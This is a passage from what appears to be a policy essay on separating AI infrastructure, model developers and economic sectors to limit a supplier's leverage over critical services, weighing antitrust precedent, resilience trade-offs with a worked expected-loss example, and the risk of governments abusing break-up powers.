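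Splitting infrastructure from models would stop a cloud company from using its data centres to favour its own model. It would also prevent one company from controlling both a bank's model and the computers it runs on. But an independent developer could still supply one model to every bank, hospital and power company in the country. To prevent that, lawmakers would also have to separate sectors, as they did with banking and commerce.

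The courts are unlikely to impose such a separation soon. One federal judge found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, and another found that it had one in advertising technology, but neither broke up the company (Hendrix 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that antitrust cases brought after the harm has occurred are too slow for technology markets. If a supplier had never made a linked threat, a case against it would face a further obstacle, because the concern would be about what it could do.

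### The costs of separation

The AT&T break-up suggests that separation does not have to slow innovation. However, *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) argues that a break-up today would bring similar benefits only if the company controls something its competitors need and those competitors are ready to enter the market. There is some evidence that they might be ready. *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek met or exceeded the performance of American companies' AI with a fraction of their resources. DeepSeek's emergence without a break-up also weakens the case for one at the model layer.

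Separate systems may perform worse even if innovation continues. A system that monitors both the grid and the payments network might detect an attack on both sooner than two systems that each monitor one. Separating memory and data would remove the knowledge a system needs to make a threat, but it would also remove this benefit. People at the two suppliers could still share warnings, but more slowly.

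Small suppliers may also be easier to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a large supplier of both services has a 1 per cent chance each year of a breach that stops them, while each of two small suppliers has a 3 per cent chance. The losses are again 10 for the grid and 2 for payments, with 18 for both together. If breaches at the small suppliers are independent, the expected annual losses are:

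- one large supplier: 0.01 × 18 = 0.18
- two small suppliers: 0.03 × 0.97 × (10 + 2) + 0.03² × 18 ≈ 0.37

Separation makes it much less likely that both services fail together, but in this case it doubles the expected loss from breaches. Whether the extra loss is worth accepting depends on how likely a linked threat is and how much the government would lose to it. If the market had two large, well-defended suppliers, using both would avoid much of the extra loss.

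A government could also use separation against companies it dislikes. A federal judge found that the Trump administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for the company's public criticism, which shows that the risk is real. Officials can also spare a company they favour. Bode (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Trump demanded the Justice Department settle its case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, days before the trial. The case could have broken up the company.

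Officials could themselves make linked threats if they had the power to order break-ups. For example, they could offer to leave a developer intact if it accepted the government's terms on military use. A law that applied the same limits to every supplier above a certain size would give officials less to bargain with than a power to decide case by case, but it would also forbid some harmless combinations. Lawmakers would face pressure to exempt these, as they did with timber in 1906, and each exemption that officials could grant or refuse would restore some of their leverage.
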